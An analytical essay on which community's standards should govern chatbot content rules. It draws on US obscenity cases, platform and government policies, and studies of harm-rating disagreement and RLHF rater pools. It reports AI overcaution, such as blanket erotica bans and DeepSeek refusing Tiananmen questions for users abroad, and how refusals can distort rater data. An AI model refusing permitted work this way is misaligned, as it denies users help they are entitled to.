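Jeffrey Kilbride and James Schaffer sent unsolicited emails that advertised adult websites. On appeal, they argued that senders who cannot control where their work goes are held to the standards of the least tolerant community in the country, according to *Speech*, a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. According to FindLaw's *US v. Kilbride* (2009), the court ruled that online obscenity requires a national standard, but it let the convictions stand because the trial judge's failure to tell the jury so was not a plain error.

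*Internet Obscenity Conviction Requires Assessment of National Community Standards* (2009), a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, called a national standard the only logical outcome for a medium where people's locations can't be reliably established. Albert thinks the judges probably misread *Ashcroft*. The new rule did little for defendants at first. The Ninth Circuit (2012) upheld another conviction for material sent over the internet, even though the judge had told the jurors to apply the standards of their own part of California.

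Just over three months after *Kilbride*, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, reached the opposite conclusion. Paul Little made pornography in Los Angeles under the name Max Hardcore. A postal inspector in Tampa ordered five of his DVDs to a post office box there, and investigators copied trailers from his websites, whose servers were also in Tampa. The jury judged all of it by the standards of the Middle District of Florida and convicted him.

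In *USA v. Paul F. Little* (2010), Little argued that he had never aimed his websites at Florida. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions and declined to follow *Kilbride*. It treated the justices' support for a national standard in *Ashcroft* as passing remarks, which do not bind lower courts. It also acknowledged that *Miller* had meant to protect permissive places as much as strict ones, and said the problem arose partly because the justices could not have foreseen the internet.

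*Little* lets the government influence which community will judge the material, because an investigator decides where to place the order. EFF describes an earlier case, *United States v. Thomas*, in which a jury applied Tennessee's standards to a site run from California. A national standard removes the government's advantage, but Hilden (2010), in *Should the Obscenity Standard for Internet Speech Be National, or Local?*, raises the objection that it amounts to censorship by the majority. Permissive cities would be held to the standards of the country as a whole instead of those of one strict district.

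A federal trial court in Washington soon agreed with the Florida view, and Fordham IPLJ's *The Internet, Obscenity, and Community Standards* (2011) said the Supreme Court might have to settle the matter. The Court never did, and Little did not pursue the point. Albert reports that federal cases over films of consenting adults ended in 2014.

### A definition without a community

Some members of Congress want to remove the community from the obscenity test altogether. In May 2025 Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would add a new definition of obscenity to federal communications law. An image or film would be obscene if it appealed to the prurient interest, showed sexual acts or lewd nudity with the "objective intent to arouse", and lacked serious value. The bill would drop the current test's references to the average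 person, community standards and patent offensiveness. Its definition covers only visual material, so the novelist's prose would fall outside it.

Sen. Mike Lee's office announced an earlier version of the bill in *Sen. Lee Introduces the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022), which argued that the *Miller* test runs into serious trouble on the internet. In 2025 Lee said that vague definitions had let extreme pornography reach countless children. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Sen. Mike Lee's obscenity bill could set the stage for a nationwide* (2025) reported that the bill had alarmed free-speech advocates and might lead to a national ban on pornography.

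The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lee introduced it. In June 2026, *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act*, an entry in the online bill tracker LegiList, still listed that referral as the latest action. Even if the bill passed, defendants could still argue that *Miller* protected them, because Congress cannot narrow First Amendment protections by statute.

The bill also would not end the argument about whose reaction counts. Jurors would still have to decide what appeals to the prurient interest, but the statute would no longer require them to imagine anyone else's reaction.

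### Facebook's worldwide rulebook

Facebook's staff wrote one rulebook for the whole world, so they never had to choose between the standards of Tampa and Los Angeles. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, whose work Albert draws on, argued that the early decisions of platforms like Facebook reflected distinctly American values. A company's worldwide standard may therefore be one country's standard applied everywhere.

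In his February 2017 open letter *Building Global Community*, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg wrote that some European cultures accept nudity more readily than many communities in the Middle East or Asia. He proposed that users set their own limits for nudity, violence, graphic content and profanity. Anyone who made no choice would get whatever the majority in their region had chosen, "like a referendum". Facebook would remove a post for everybody only if it went beyond the most permissive setting.

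This would have been the largest attempt yet to ask communities what they tolerate. But Facebook would have made the hardest choice, where to draw the regions. A region that combined a liberal capital with a conservative countryside would have repeated the problem of Berkeley and Bakersfield, although anyone outvoted could have changed their own setting.

Facebook never introduced the regional votes and kept a single rulebook. In 2018 Zuckerberg instead proposed an independent body to review difficult decisions, which became the Oversight Board. Facebook's sister service Instagram later gave users some control over how much sensitive material it recommended to them, but no region's majority sets the default.

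Albert argues that payment companies and platforms now set a baseline, and that a local community's views matter only if they are stricter. A conservative country can get a post blocked within its borders, but a liberal one cannot make Facebook restore a post that the worldwide rules forbid.

### Governments as the voice of the community

AI companies have mostly copied Facebook's approach. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are each a single document for users in many countries. Some governments have responded with standards of their own.

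China's national rules are the most thorough. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit output that incites subversion of the state, as well as violent and obscene material. A 2024 technical standard added a test for compliance. To pass, a service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

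The second figure is an exception to Albert's pattern, because it is a state's limit on over-refusal. But officials decide what belongs in each set, and nobody surveys Chinese adults to learn whether they share the values the rules attribute to them. A company can therefore learn from these measures what the government wants, but very little about what the public would tolerate.

The US government sets standards for the AI models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology to avoid was diversity, equity and inclusion. Guidance issued that December required agencies to put these requirements into their contracts. The order does not bind what companies sell to the public, and a company can comply by giving agencies a separate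 version. It could still affect everyone if companies found it cheaper to train one model that satisfied the government.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Within days xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also said it would stop Grok from generating such images from scratch in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February.

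During the dispute, Musk wrote that Grok should allow roughly as much nudity of imaginary adults as R-rated films do. He called this the de facto standard in America and said it would vary elsewhere with each country's laws. Grok's default was thus an American standard, which other countries could change only through legislation.

### Does the strictest place win?

Brennan's prediction assumed that sellers could not discover what each place would tolerate, could not keep their goods out of strict places, and had more to lose from a prosecution than from caution. Some American pornographers did soften everything to suit the least tolerant community, as he expected, but others edited different versions for different markets or refused to ship to conservative areas.

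Chatbot companies have the same options, and their position is easier because they can usually estimate a user's country from an internet address or payment details. In *How Geotargeting Will Change Online Obscenity Jurisprudence*, Kjar (2010) argued that software of this kind had undermined the premise of *Ashcroft*, and suggested sparing publishers from liability in any state they had actively blocked. A company that can tell which country a user is in does not have to apply Indonesian standards to the novelist in Amsterdam.

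The Grok dispute only partly fits Brennan's prediction. xAI tightened one rule for everybody after two countries had blocked Grok, but regulators in Britain and California were also investigating, so the pressure did not come only from the strictest places. It blocked other images by location. OpenAI took a third course in China by not offering ChatGPT there. This leaves Chinese users without the product, but OpenAI does not have to apply Chinese rules to users elsewhere.

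The Chinese company DeepSeek is the clearest case of one country's standard reaching users everywhere. When it released its chatbot abroad in January 2025, the chatbot declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, even with users who had never been subject to Chinese law. DeepSeek also published the model for anyone to download. A developer cannot keep a freely copied file out of a particular country, so Stevens's description of the early internet fits downloadable models much better than it fits ChatGPT.

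OpenAI's 2024 ban on erotica was stricter than the law of any American community, which fits Brennan's fear of self-censorship. But OpenAI justified the rule by appealing to workplace norms, and the later delays coincided with efforts to verify users' ages. Nothing in that history suggests that OpenAI was obeying a distant country. Brennan was right that national and worldwide distributors tend towards caution, but for chatbots, fear of a strict community is only one of several reasons for it, and probably not the main one when a company can separate its markets.

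### Who loses under each choice

Separating markets by **country** is practical because countries have laws, courts and censuses, and a company can survey a representative sample of their adults. But it disadvantages people who disagree with their country's majority. A novelist in a conservative country would be refused help with a scene even if every likely reader of the book would welcome it. If a government decides the country's standards without consulting the public, the majority may be disadvantaged too.

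Dividing people by **language** is easy for a chatbot, because it can always detect the language of a request. This would suit slurs and swear words, whose force depends on the language, but it makes little sense for sexual content. English speakers in Lagos, London and Salt Lake City would all come under one standard, and an Indonesian novelist who writes in English would get a different answer from one who writes in Indonesian. For languages with few speakers, the standard would be set by a handful of raters or borrowed from a larger neighbouring language.

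The **users of the product** have the best claim to decide what they read in private. But a company that consults its users reaches only those who stayed. If it refuses to write explicit scenes, novelists who want them will go elsewhere, and a later survey of users will show less demand for such scenes, making the refusal appear to match what users want. Users are also the wrong people to ask when somebody else bears the harm. For example, users asked Grok for sexualised pictures of real women, most of whom were not consulted.

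The argument for asking the **people affected by the output** matches the reasoning of *Labaye*, which replaced a test of the community's tolerance with a test of harm to identifiable people or to society. But almost anyone can claim to be affected. Kennedy's eavesdropper was affected in the sense of being offended by a page that nobody had sent. A company that counted every such claim would again be applying the standards of the most easily offended community, so it has to separate the people whom an output depicts, targets or endangers from those who only dislike that it exists.

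With that limit, the right community depends on the kind of harm. If a sexual image shows a person's likeness, that person's views should count for more than those of any national majority, wherever the person lives. For a slur, the group it targets and the language it belongs to matter more than where the user lives. The novelist's scene has no such victim, so although a company may have to respect the law where the novelist lives, the tastes of adults in another country are a poor reason to refuse.

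## Measuring how judgements of harm differ between groups

Once a company has chosen a community, it has to find out what its members will tolerate. If it follows the standards of adults in the novelist's country, it needs to know how many of them would object to the scene. American courts needed the same kind of information for half a century and, as Albert observes, never settled how to get it. AI researchers have since collected hundreds of thousands of ratings of harmful text and images. These ratings are better evidence than the courts had, but it is easy to conclude too much from them.

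### What courts accepted as proof

In *Hamling*, the case about the illustrated brochure, the defendants called experts to show that the brochure was neither prurient nor patently offensive. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury did not have to believe them and that prosecutors needed no experts of their own. Jurors could rely on their "own knowledge of the views of the average person" in the area.

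The defence had also offered a survey in which a San Diego State University student asked people at random around the city whether adults should be able to buy and view the material. The trial judge excluded it because it did not address national standards. *Miller* had since made local opinion relevant, so the student had asked roughly the right people, but the Court still upheld the exclusion. It said trial judges have wide discretion over expert evidence, and noted that the defence's own lawyers had described the San Diego findings as consistent with a national survey.

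In *Smith v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may refuse to ask prospective jurors how they understand community standards. The Court thought this question was no more appropriate than asking them to define "reasonableness".

Courts were much stricter with Barbara Nitke, a photographer who tried to prove that standards differ. She took art photographs of adults engaged in unconventional sexual practices, and she challenged a federal ban on sending obscene material to minors online, arguing that it covered pictures that were obscene in some communities and lawful in others. A three-judge court in New York ruled against her in July 2005. According to *Nitke v. Gonzales*, the Department of Justice's brief in the appeal that followed, the judges found that she had not shown how much speech the law covered, how much of it lacked serious value but would be lawful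 in some communities, or whether standards varied enough to make inconsistent verdicts a bigger risk for online publishers than for traditional pornographers.

Nitke's side submitted more than 1,000 photographs, stories, poems and other works that were acceptable where their creators lived, but it had no evidence that any other community would find them obscene. Its expert showed that some states prosecute more often than others but conceded that he could not determine the standard in any given region. The Department of Justice, the opposing party, objected to the expert's evidence. The objection was sound because prosecution rates reflect prosecutors' priorities as well as local opinion. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2006 without comment.

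The two rules are inconsistent about evidence. A juror may rely on their own knowledge of the local standard without any evidence, while someone who claims that standards differ between places must prove it with data that hardly anyone had collected. A company makes the same mistake when it trusts its staff's sense of what users will accept but asks critics for statistics.

### Surveys and search data in obscenity trials

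Some defendants did pay for data. One federal court rejected a telephone poll because respondents had not seen the material, and a state court said the best method would be to show it to randomly selected adults. Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues used that method in western Tennessee for the defence in a Memphis case, as reported in *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (1995). They randomly assigned 123 residents to watch one of three sexually explicit films from the case, a compilation of violence against women from "slasher" films, or an ordinary film.

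Residents said that the explicit films did not appeal to a shameful or morbid interest in sex and were not patently offensive. They were much less accepting when asked to imagine the same films with rape and bondage, and almost nobody accepted the idea of actors under 18. The researchers had residents imagine these versions partly because the prosecutor had not ruled out arresting them for showing such films. The law was being enforced against the explicit films, which residents accepted, but not against slasher films, which any video shop could rent out even though there was no sign that a majority of residents accepted them.

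The defendant, Ellwest Stereo, paid for the study. Of 496 people who completed a telephone interview, 254 agreed to watch a film, 227 still agreed after hearing that it might be X-rated, and 123 took part. The researchers set quotas for age, education, race and sex, but these did not balance religiosity, the trait most likely to matter for a film about sex. Among the viewers, 25 per cent called themselves very religious, compared with 40 per cent of the 478 people in a separate telephone survey. The result probably overstates how tolerant western Tennessee was, though the viewers' rejection of other material suggests that they weren't simply approving everything.

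An earlier study by the same group, in Charlotte, North Carolina, suggests that raters asked to speak for their neighbours may misjudge them. Far more residents thought that they personally should be allowed to see the films than thought that the community tolerated them. Linz and colleagues attribute this gap to two years of well-publicised arrests, from which people inferred that their neighbours must disapprove. They call this "prosecution-induced intolerance". In Tennessee, viewers made the opposite error about slasher films, believing that most other people tolerated them. In both places people seem to have judged their neighbours by what the authorities allowed. Raters who have often seen chatbots refuse sexual requests may likewise conclude that most people object to such requests. A company that trained on that belief would be treating an effect of its own refusals as evidence of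 public opinion.

Search records don't depend on volunteers. In a 2008 case in Pensacola, Florida, the defence planned to use Google data showing that local people searched for "orgy" more often than for "apple pie". The comparison exposes a gap between public attitudes and private behaviour, but it measures only demand. A few enthusiasts can account for many searches, and people who avoid pornography because it offends them leave no record of their objection. A chatbot company that counted requests for explicit scenes would learn how many users want them, but not how many people object to them.

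### Harm ratings across countries

To compare communities properly, researchers need people in different places to rate the same items. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. They found 1,062 candidate records in a search of major conferences, but only eight datasets qualified. They reanalysed all eight with the same method. The table shows their results for four that later work builds on: Jiang and colleagues' 2021 survey on the severity of harmful online content, and the DICES, D3CODE and PRISM datasets.

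| Dataset | Raters | What they rated | Raters per item | Variation between raters explained by culture | Items unsafe to only one cultural group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (2021) | About 1,400 in eight countries | Severity of 66 harmful topics | 742 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| DICES-990 (2023) | 119 in the US and India | Safety of 990 chatbot conversations | 52 | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| D3CODE (2024) | About 4,300 in at least ten countries | Offensiveness of about 4,600 texts | 30 | 5.2% | 10.9% |
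| PRISM (2024) | About 1,300 in at least ten countries | Safety of their own chatbot conversations | 1 | 1.4% | Not measurable |

The fifth column comes from a statistical model that splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + this rater's strictness + this item's harmfulness + remainder

Some raters are strict about everything and others are lenient. Saakyan and colleagues measured how much strictness varied between raters, then added each rater's cultural zone to their statistical model to see how much of that variation it accounted for. The zones group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and by shared history and religion. Across the eight datasets, culture accounted for an average of 5.1 per cent of the variation in strictness. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity accounted for 5.2 per cent. Adding culture to a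 model that already included demographics accounted for another 4.6 per cent, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the eight datasets.

CulturalFrames, a dataset that covers stereotypes in AI-generated pictures, pulls the average up. Culture explained 18.4 per cent there, but raters from each culture judged a different set of pictures, so some of that difference may come from the pictures. Without CulturalFrames, the average for culture falls to about 3.2 per cent. With or without it, where raters come from predicts little about how strict they are.

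Two countries might be equally strict on average but disagree about particular items, with one objecting to blasphemy and the other to racial jokes. To look for such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups according to whether their values were more traditional or more secular, and whether they put more weight on survival or on self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. For each group, they estimated the probability that a majority would call the item unsafe. They multiplied this by the probability that every other group with enough ratings would call it safe, and flagged the item if the result was above 0.5.

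One flagged text asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Because there were so few raters, the method estimates the chance that a majority of each group would object, rather than treating either group as unanimous. That chance is 98.4 per cent for the first group and 0.2 per cent for the second. For these two groups alone, the score is the chance that a majority of the first would object multiplied by the chance that a majority of the second would not, which is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

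In most of the datasets, about a tenth of the items scored above 0.5. A safety team that left out the one group that objected would have labelled them safe. But a group needs only three raters to count. With two groups of three, an item scores 0.64 and is flagged if all three raters object in one group and only one objects in the other. Some of the flagged items may therefore be due to chance, and when the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, the share flagged fell to about 3 per cent. On rating scales, anything above "completely safe" normally counted as unsafe, which also made items easier to flag.

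The measure also counts only missed harm. It leaves out any item that one group considers harmless and the other three consider harmful, although a company that refused it everywhere would be imposing a majority's taste on that group. The one-in-ten figure therefore does not estimate over-refusal, which is the problem the novelist faces.

Even so, these data come close to what the judges wanted from Nitke, because they record how often people in different places reached different verdicts on the same material. D3CODE does this best, with many raters per item and a balance of ages and genders within each cultural zone. PRISM cannot be used this way, because only one person rated each conversation. DICES covers only two countries, and all its raters from one of the two cultural groups belonged to a single ethnicity, so it cannot separate culture from ethnicity.

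### Disagreement inside one country

Americans disagree with one another too. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States through the survey site Prolific to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. Three members of the group a post concerned and three non-members rated how toxic the post would be to that group.

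Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Outsiders more often called a post toxic when group members did not, especially for posts about women and LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. A company that relies on outsiders may therefore censor one group's ordinary conversation while letting through insults to another, and it cannot fix this by making the whole system stricter or more lenient.

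With three raters on each side, however, some of those disagreements would occur even if the groups thought alike. Suppose every rater in both groups has a 70 per cent chance of calling a certain post toxic. Two panels of three would then reach opposite majority verdicts about 34 per cent of the time. If the chance were 90 per cent, they would do so about 5 per cent of the time. Suvarna and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between the two sides' ratings, so group membership matters, but the 27.5 per cent figure does not measure how much. The posts also came from an existing collection of machine-written toxic text.

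In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) instead asked many people about few items. They had 100 Americans on Prolific each rate the same 150 chatbot requests for harm, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. They also asked raters about their demographics, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

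The topic of a request explained 27 per cent of the variation in the scores. The raters' traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model allowed for combinations of traits, such as political differences mattering more among people who had experienced online abuse. Raters who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm scores, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. The researchers point out that they chose requests that differed widely in harm, which limits how much of the variation traits could explain. The study covers only requests, so it cannot show how people would judge the scene that a chatbot wrote for the novelist.

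### Group membership, personal values and unclear items

Raters may disagree because they belong to different groups, because they hold different values regardless of group, or because they interpret an unclear item differently. A company needs to know which, since recruiting raters from more countries will not help if the item is unclear.

Group membership has a real but small average effect. The percentages from the two main analyses are not directly comparable. Culture accounts for 5 per cent of the differences in strictness between raters, while the 2.3 per cent in PluriHarms is a share of all variation in the scores and includes psychological traits as well as demographics. Neither figure supports the idea that people from one country or ethnic group share a single view of harm.

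**Personal values** probably matter more, but the evidence is harder to quantify. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' moral values, or their individual rating habits, predicted safety labels better than demographics did. In PluriHarms, researchers asked the language model GPT-4.1 to predict a rater's scores for requests it had not seen. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 when it had that rater's own scores for 100 other requests, and by about 25 when it had everyone's average scores instead. Some of that difference may come from how people use the scale, since one rater's 60 can mean the same as another's 80.

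A summary of each rater's values, which GPT-4.1 itself had written from the same scores, helped less than the scores themselves and left an error of about 23 points.

**Unclear items** are the least understood of the three. In ModelCitizens, agreement among raters was only moderate, between 0.30 and 0.47 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. To test whether missing context was the cause, the researchers had GPT-4o invent a comment before and after each post, then asked people to rate the posts again with these comments. Disagreement between group members and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups. If ambiguity had been the main cause, disagreement should have fallen for all eight groups. But the invented comments also gave raters something new to disagree about, so the test is inconclusive. A simpler check is to ask the same rater about the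 same item some weeks later. A rater who gives a different answer was probably unsure what the item meant, while one who gives the same answer probably holds a view.

### Harms that unite people and harms that divide them

People agree far more about kinds of harm than about individual cases. The 66 items in Jiang and colleagues' survey were topics rather than actual posts. Saakyan and colleagues found that every topic counted as unsafe under their usual definition, and differences appeared only when they raised the threshold. Even then, only two topics were judged unsafe by just one cultural group. Cultural groups still differed over how severe the topics were, which matters to a company deciding what to police first.

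The strongest agreement concerns children. Almost nobody in Tennessee accepted the use of actors under 18, even among people who did not object to explicit films. In PluriHarms, mentions of harm to children, self-harm and crime raised scores, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower scores. Raters disagreed most in the middle and upper-middle of the scale. One request that divided them was for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, which a researcher or a person in danger might want to know. There is little evidence about the extremes because, by design, only about nine of the 150 requests were at or next to either end of the scale.

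People disagree much more about religion, sexuality and remarks about ethnic groups. One text in the reanalysis congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries judged it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that put more weight on survival. Raters divided differently over the comment about the Catholic Church, so a country that is strict about one subject may be relaxed about another. A single overall score for each country would hide this problem, which Kennedy raised in *Ashcroft*.

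The novelist's scene is divisive, but nationality may not best predict who objects to it. In PluriHarms, raters who valued power and authority over universal concern for others gave more weight to sexual content when they judged harm. The effect was small and appeared among Americans answering the same questions on the same website. More than half of the Tennessee viewers called themselves conservative, yet the group accepted explicit films of consenting adults, so a company that assumed a conservative area would reject the scene might well be wrong.

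### Errors in reading the numbers

The most common mistake is to assume that people in a country share one opinion. Since culture explains so little of the difference between raters, most disagreement occurs within cultural zones, and an average for Brazil or India represents few people there. The categories are also crude. The cultural map places the Philippines in its "Latin America" zone, and the four-way division can group Confucian countries with Orthodox European ones. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend recording the country where raters were born or have lived longest, because recent migrants may not share local attitudes and some people with several nationalities report whichever earns them the most.

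Online panels miss much of the population, including people who have no internet access or have never heard of sites such as Prolific. Recruiting from many countries doesn't guarantee variety. NLPositionality, one of the eight datasets, had raters in at least ten countries, but 97 per cent of them came from a single cultural zone. Demographic checks can also miss important differences. The Tennessee viewers did not differ significantly from respondents to the larger telephone survey in race, sex or education, but they were much less religious.

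Translation can make groups appear to differ when they don't. ModelCitizens and PluriHarms avoided this problem by using only English and only people in the United States, so they cannot support claims about other countries. Word choice can cause a similar problem within English. Linz and colleagues asked residents what was "acceptable" to them but what was "tolerated" by others, and acknowledged that the different wording kept them from directly comparing the answers. American prosecutors had long insisted that acceptance was the stricter test. A company that finds Indonesians stricter than Germans has to rule out the possibility that its Indonesian word for "harmful" is milder than its German one, so that more things qualify.

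Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four fairly small language models, two of them trained on real ratings, could replace a survey by imitating people from each culture. On D3CODE, the only one of the three test datasets with all four cultural groups, the models did not reliably beat a program that answered "unsafe" every time. The models were more useful for picking out items likely to divide people, which researchers could then put to human raters.

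The average result of a representative survey can hide the views of a small group. Suppose a slur targets 2 per cent of a country's adults, and 90 per cent of them consider it harmful, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A national survey would find that about 21 per cent of adults consider the slur harmful, and a company that followed the majority would allow it. In a sample of 1,000 people, about 20 would belong to the targeted group, and the company could not identify their answers unless it had asked about group membership.

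## Recruiting and instructing the raters

A company that trains a chatbot may rely on far fewer people than a survey does. In 2022, OpenAI reported hiring about 40 people to make the choices that trained its models, and Anthropic reported that about 20 people supplied most of its rating data. With so few raters, a lot depends on whom a company picks and what it tells them to look for.

### The rater pools of 2022

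*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and how it screened them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked answers by quality. The researchers did the same tasks and treated 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements as a rough pass mark. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of seven. OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by their demographics, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

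Nineteen of the raters answered an anonymous survey. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, with about four people each, followed by Americans, with three. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers started with experienced US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80 per cent of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well. Later they added workers from Upwork. They had also tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries,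 but thought the quality was lower after spot checks and never studied the question systematically.

The researchers did not drop any raters for disagreeing with them. When they checked afterwards, raters and researchers had chosen the same answer only about 63 per cent of the time. With chance agreement at 50 per cent, that is a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the requests. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. The roughly 44,000 comparisons therefore cover only the kinds of harm they thought to try.

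OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test, and this group agreed about 77 per cent of the time. The screening apparently did little to make raters consistent, and any effect it had was on which standard they shared.

### How much forty people can reveal

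Suppose a company wants to know what share of adults would object to the novelist's scene, and asks a random sample. The usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of raters)

If 40 raters split evenly, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 40), or about 15 percentage points either way. The true share of objectors could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent, so the company would not know which side had the majority. Smaller groups within the sample are much harder to measure.

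| Raters in the pool | Margin for the whole pool | People from a group that makes up 10% | Margin for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 4 | 49 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 100 | 10 points |
| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 400 | 5 points |

If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population, a random pool of 40 raters will include about four of its members, who can tell a company almost nothing about the group's views. Even a pool of 1,000 would include only about 100, leaving the estimate uncertain by about 10 points either way. If the group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random pool of 40 has a 45 per cent chance of including none of its members. A company that cares about a small group's views would do better to deliberately recruit more of its members than to enlarge the whole pool.

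Uneven workloads also make a pool of raters less informative about public opinion. If 20 people share 80 per cent of the work equally, each decides 4 per cent of the comparisons. Even if thousands of others did the rest, the pool would be no more informative than about 31 people who had contributed equally.

These figures also assume random selection, and neither company selected raters at random. Hiring more young English-speaking graduates would shrink the margin of error without making the raters more representative of the public. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually showed each comparison to only one contractor. The data for any single scene therefore usually recorded one person's choice rather than a majority's, and the reward model combined that choice with other people's choices about similar scenes.

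Who the raters are matters little if they only apply the company's own policy. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that their raters were "clearly not representative" of the people their models would affect, and did not claim that these raters were the right source of preferences.

### Who does the work now

In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), Kirk, Bean and colleagues reviewed 50 studies that used human feedback to steer language models. Almost all relied on crowdworkers, mainly from Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. In at least 13 papers, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing example requests or judging the results.

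More recent accounts describe trained staff and specialists. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports that the Canadian company Cohere used both to judge 2,303 paired answers. Cohere trained its own raters with a detailed rubric and examples, and three of them judged each pair. For requests about child sexual abuse, it used experts from an outside firm, ActiveFence. Two experts judged each of those pairs and agreed 97 per cent of the time. When they differed, the more senior one decided. Relying on the senior expert is reasonable for a subject on which almost nobody disagrees, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a love scene is too explicit.

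Press reports suggest a wider move towards specialists, though a doctorate in chemistry, for example, does not make a rater a better judge of what the public finds offensive. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, the maker of Grok, had dismissed about 500 general raters and planned to hire many more specialists. The same month, Wired reported on GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters worked on Google's AI products. It paid the specialists it employed directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other firms got $18 to $22 for the same work.

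Companies disclose little about their raters. In its system card for Claude 4, a safety document from May 2025, Anthropic said that workers on data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It promised them fair pay wherever they live, but didn't disclose their number, wages or countries. Cohere's description leaves out the same details. Workers have sued Scale AI and Surge AI for allegedly misclassifying them as independent contractors, but those complaints concern pay and employment status, not whose views the raters represented. Outsiders therefore can't work out even the simple margins in the table above for current models, let alone how many applicants failed a test because they disagreed with the company.

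Language models do some of the rating too, and they can be swayed by things that aren't in any rubric. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed 11 models two copies of the same answer, one of which began with an apology for being unable to respond, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy as safer almost every time, while Cohere's Command R tended to choose the copy without the apology. Those models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on new ones. A company that skips it might train a chatbot to apologise without changing the rest of its answer.

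### Children, sensitive adults and dissenters

Courts have had to decide whom jurors should include when they picture the community. William Pinkus sold sexual material by mail, and the judge at his trial told jurors to consider the whole community, including children. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that jurors who counted children might arrive at a much lower "average" than jurors who thought only about adults. But it let the judge include particularly sensitive adults, since they also belong to the community, as long as the instructions did not focus on them.

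AI companies hire adults as raters, but those adults may still judge an output by whether it is suitable for children. If the instructions don't say who the user is, a rater may picture a 12-year-old reading the novelist's scene and will then probably mark it down. A company that has checked that the user is an adult should tell the raters so.

A rater pool can easily include too few sensitive adults or too many. People who dislike explicit material may turn down work that involves it, just as religious residents were scarce among the Tennessee volunteers who watched explicit films. OpenAI's screening had the opposite effect, because it favoured candidates who were likely to detect sensitive content. These raters may not be upset by such content themselves, but they probably pay more attention to offence than the average person does.

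OpenAI's 75 per cent pass mark could also produce agreement by excluding raters who disagree. American courts face a similar problem with juries. A judge may dismiss a juror who refuses to follow the law, but federal appeals courts have forbidden dismissal when the juror may simply be unconvinced by the evidence, since a judge could otherwise obtain a unanimous verdict by dismissing the dissenters.

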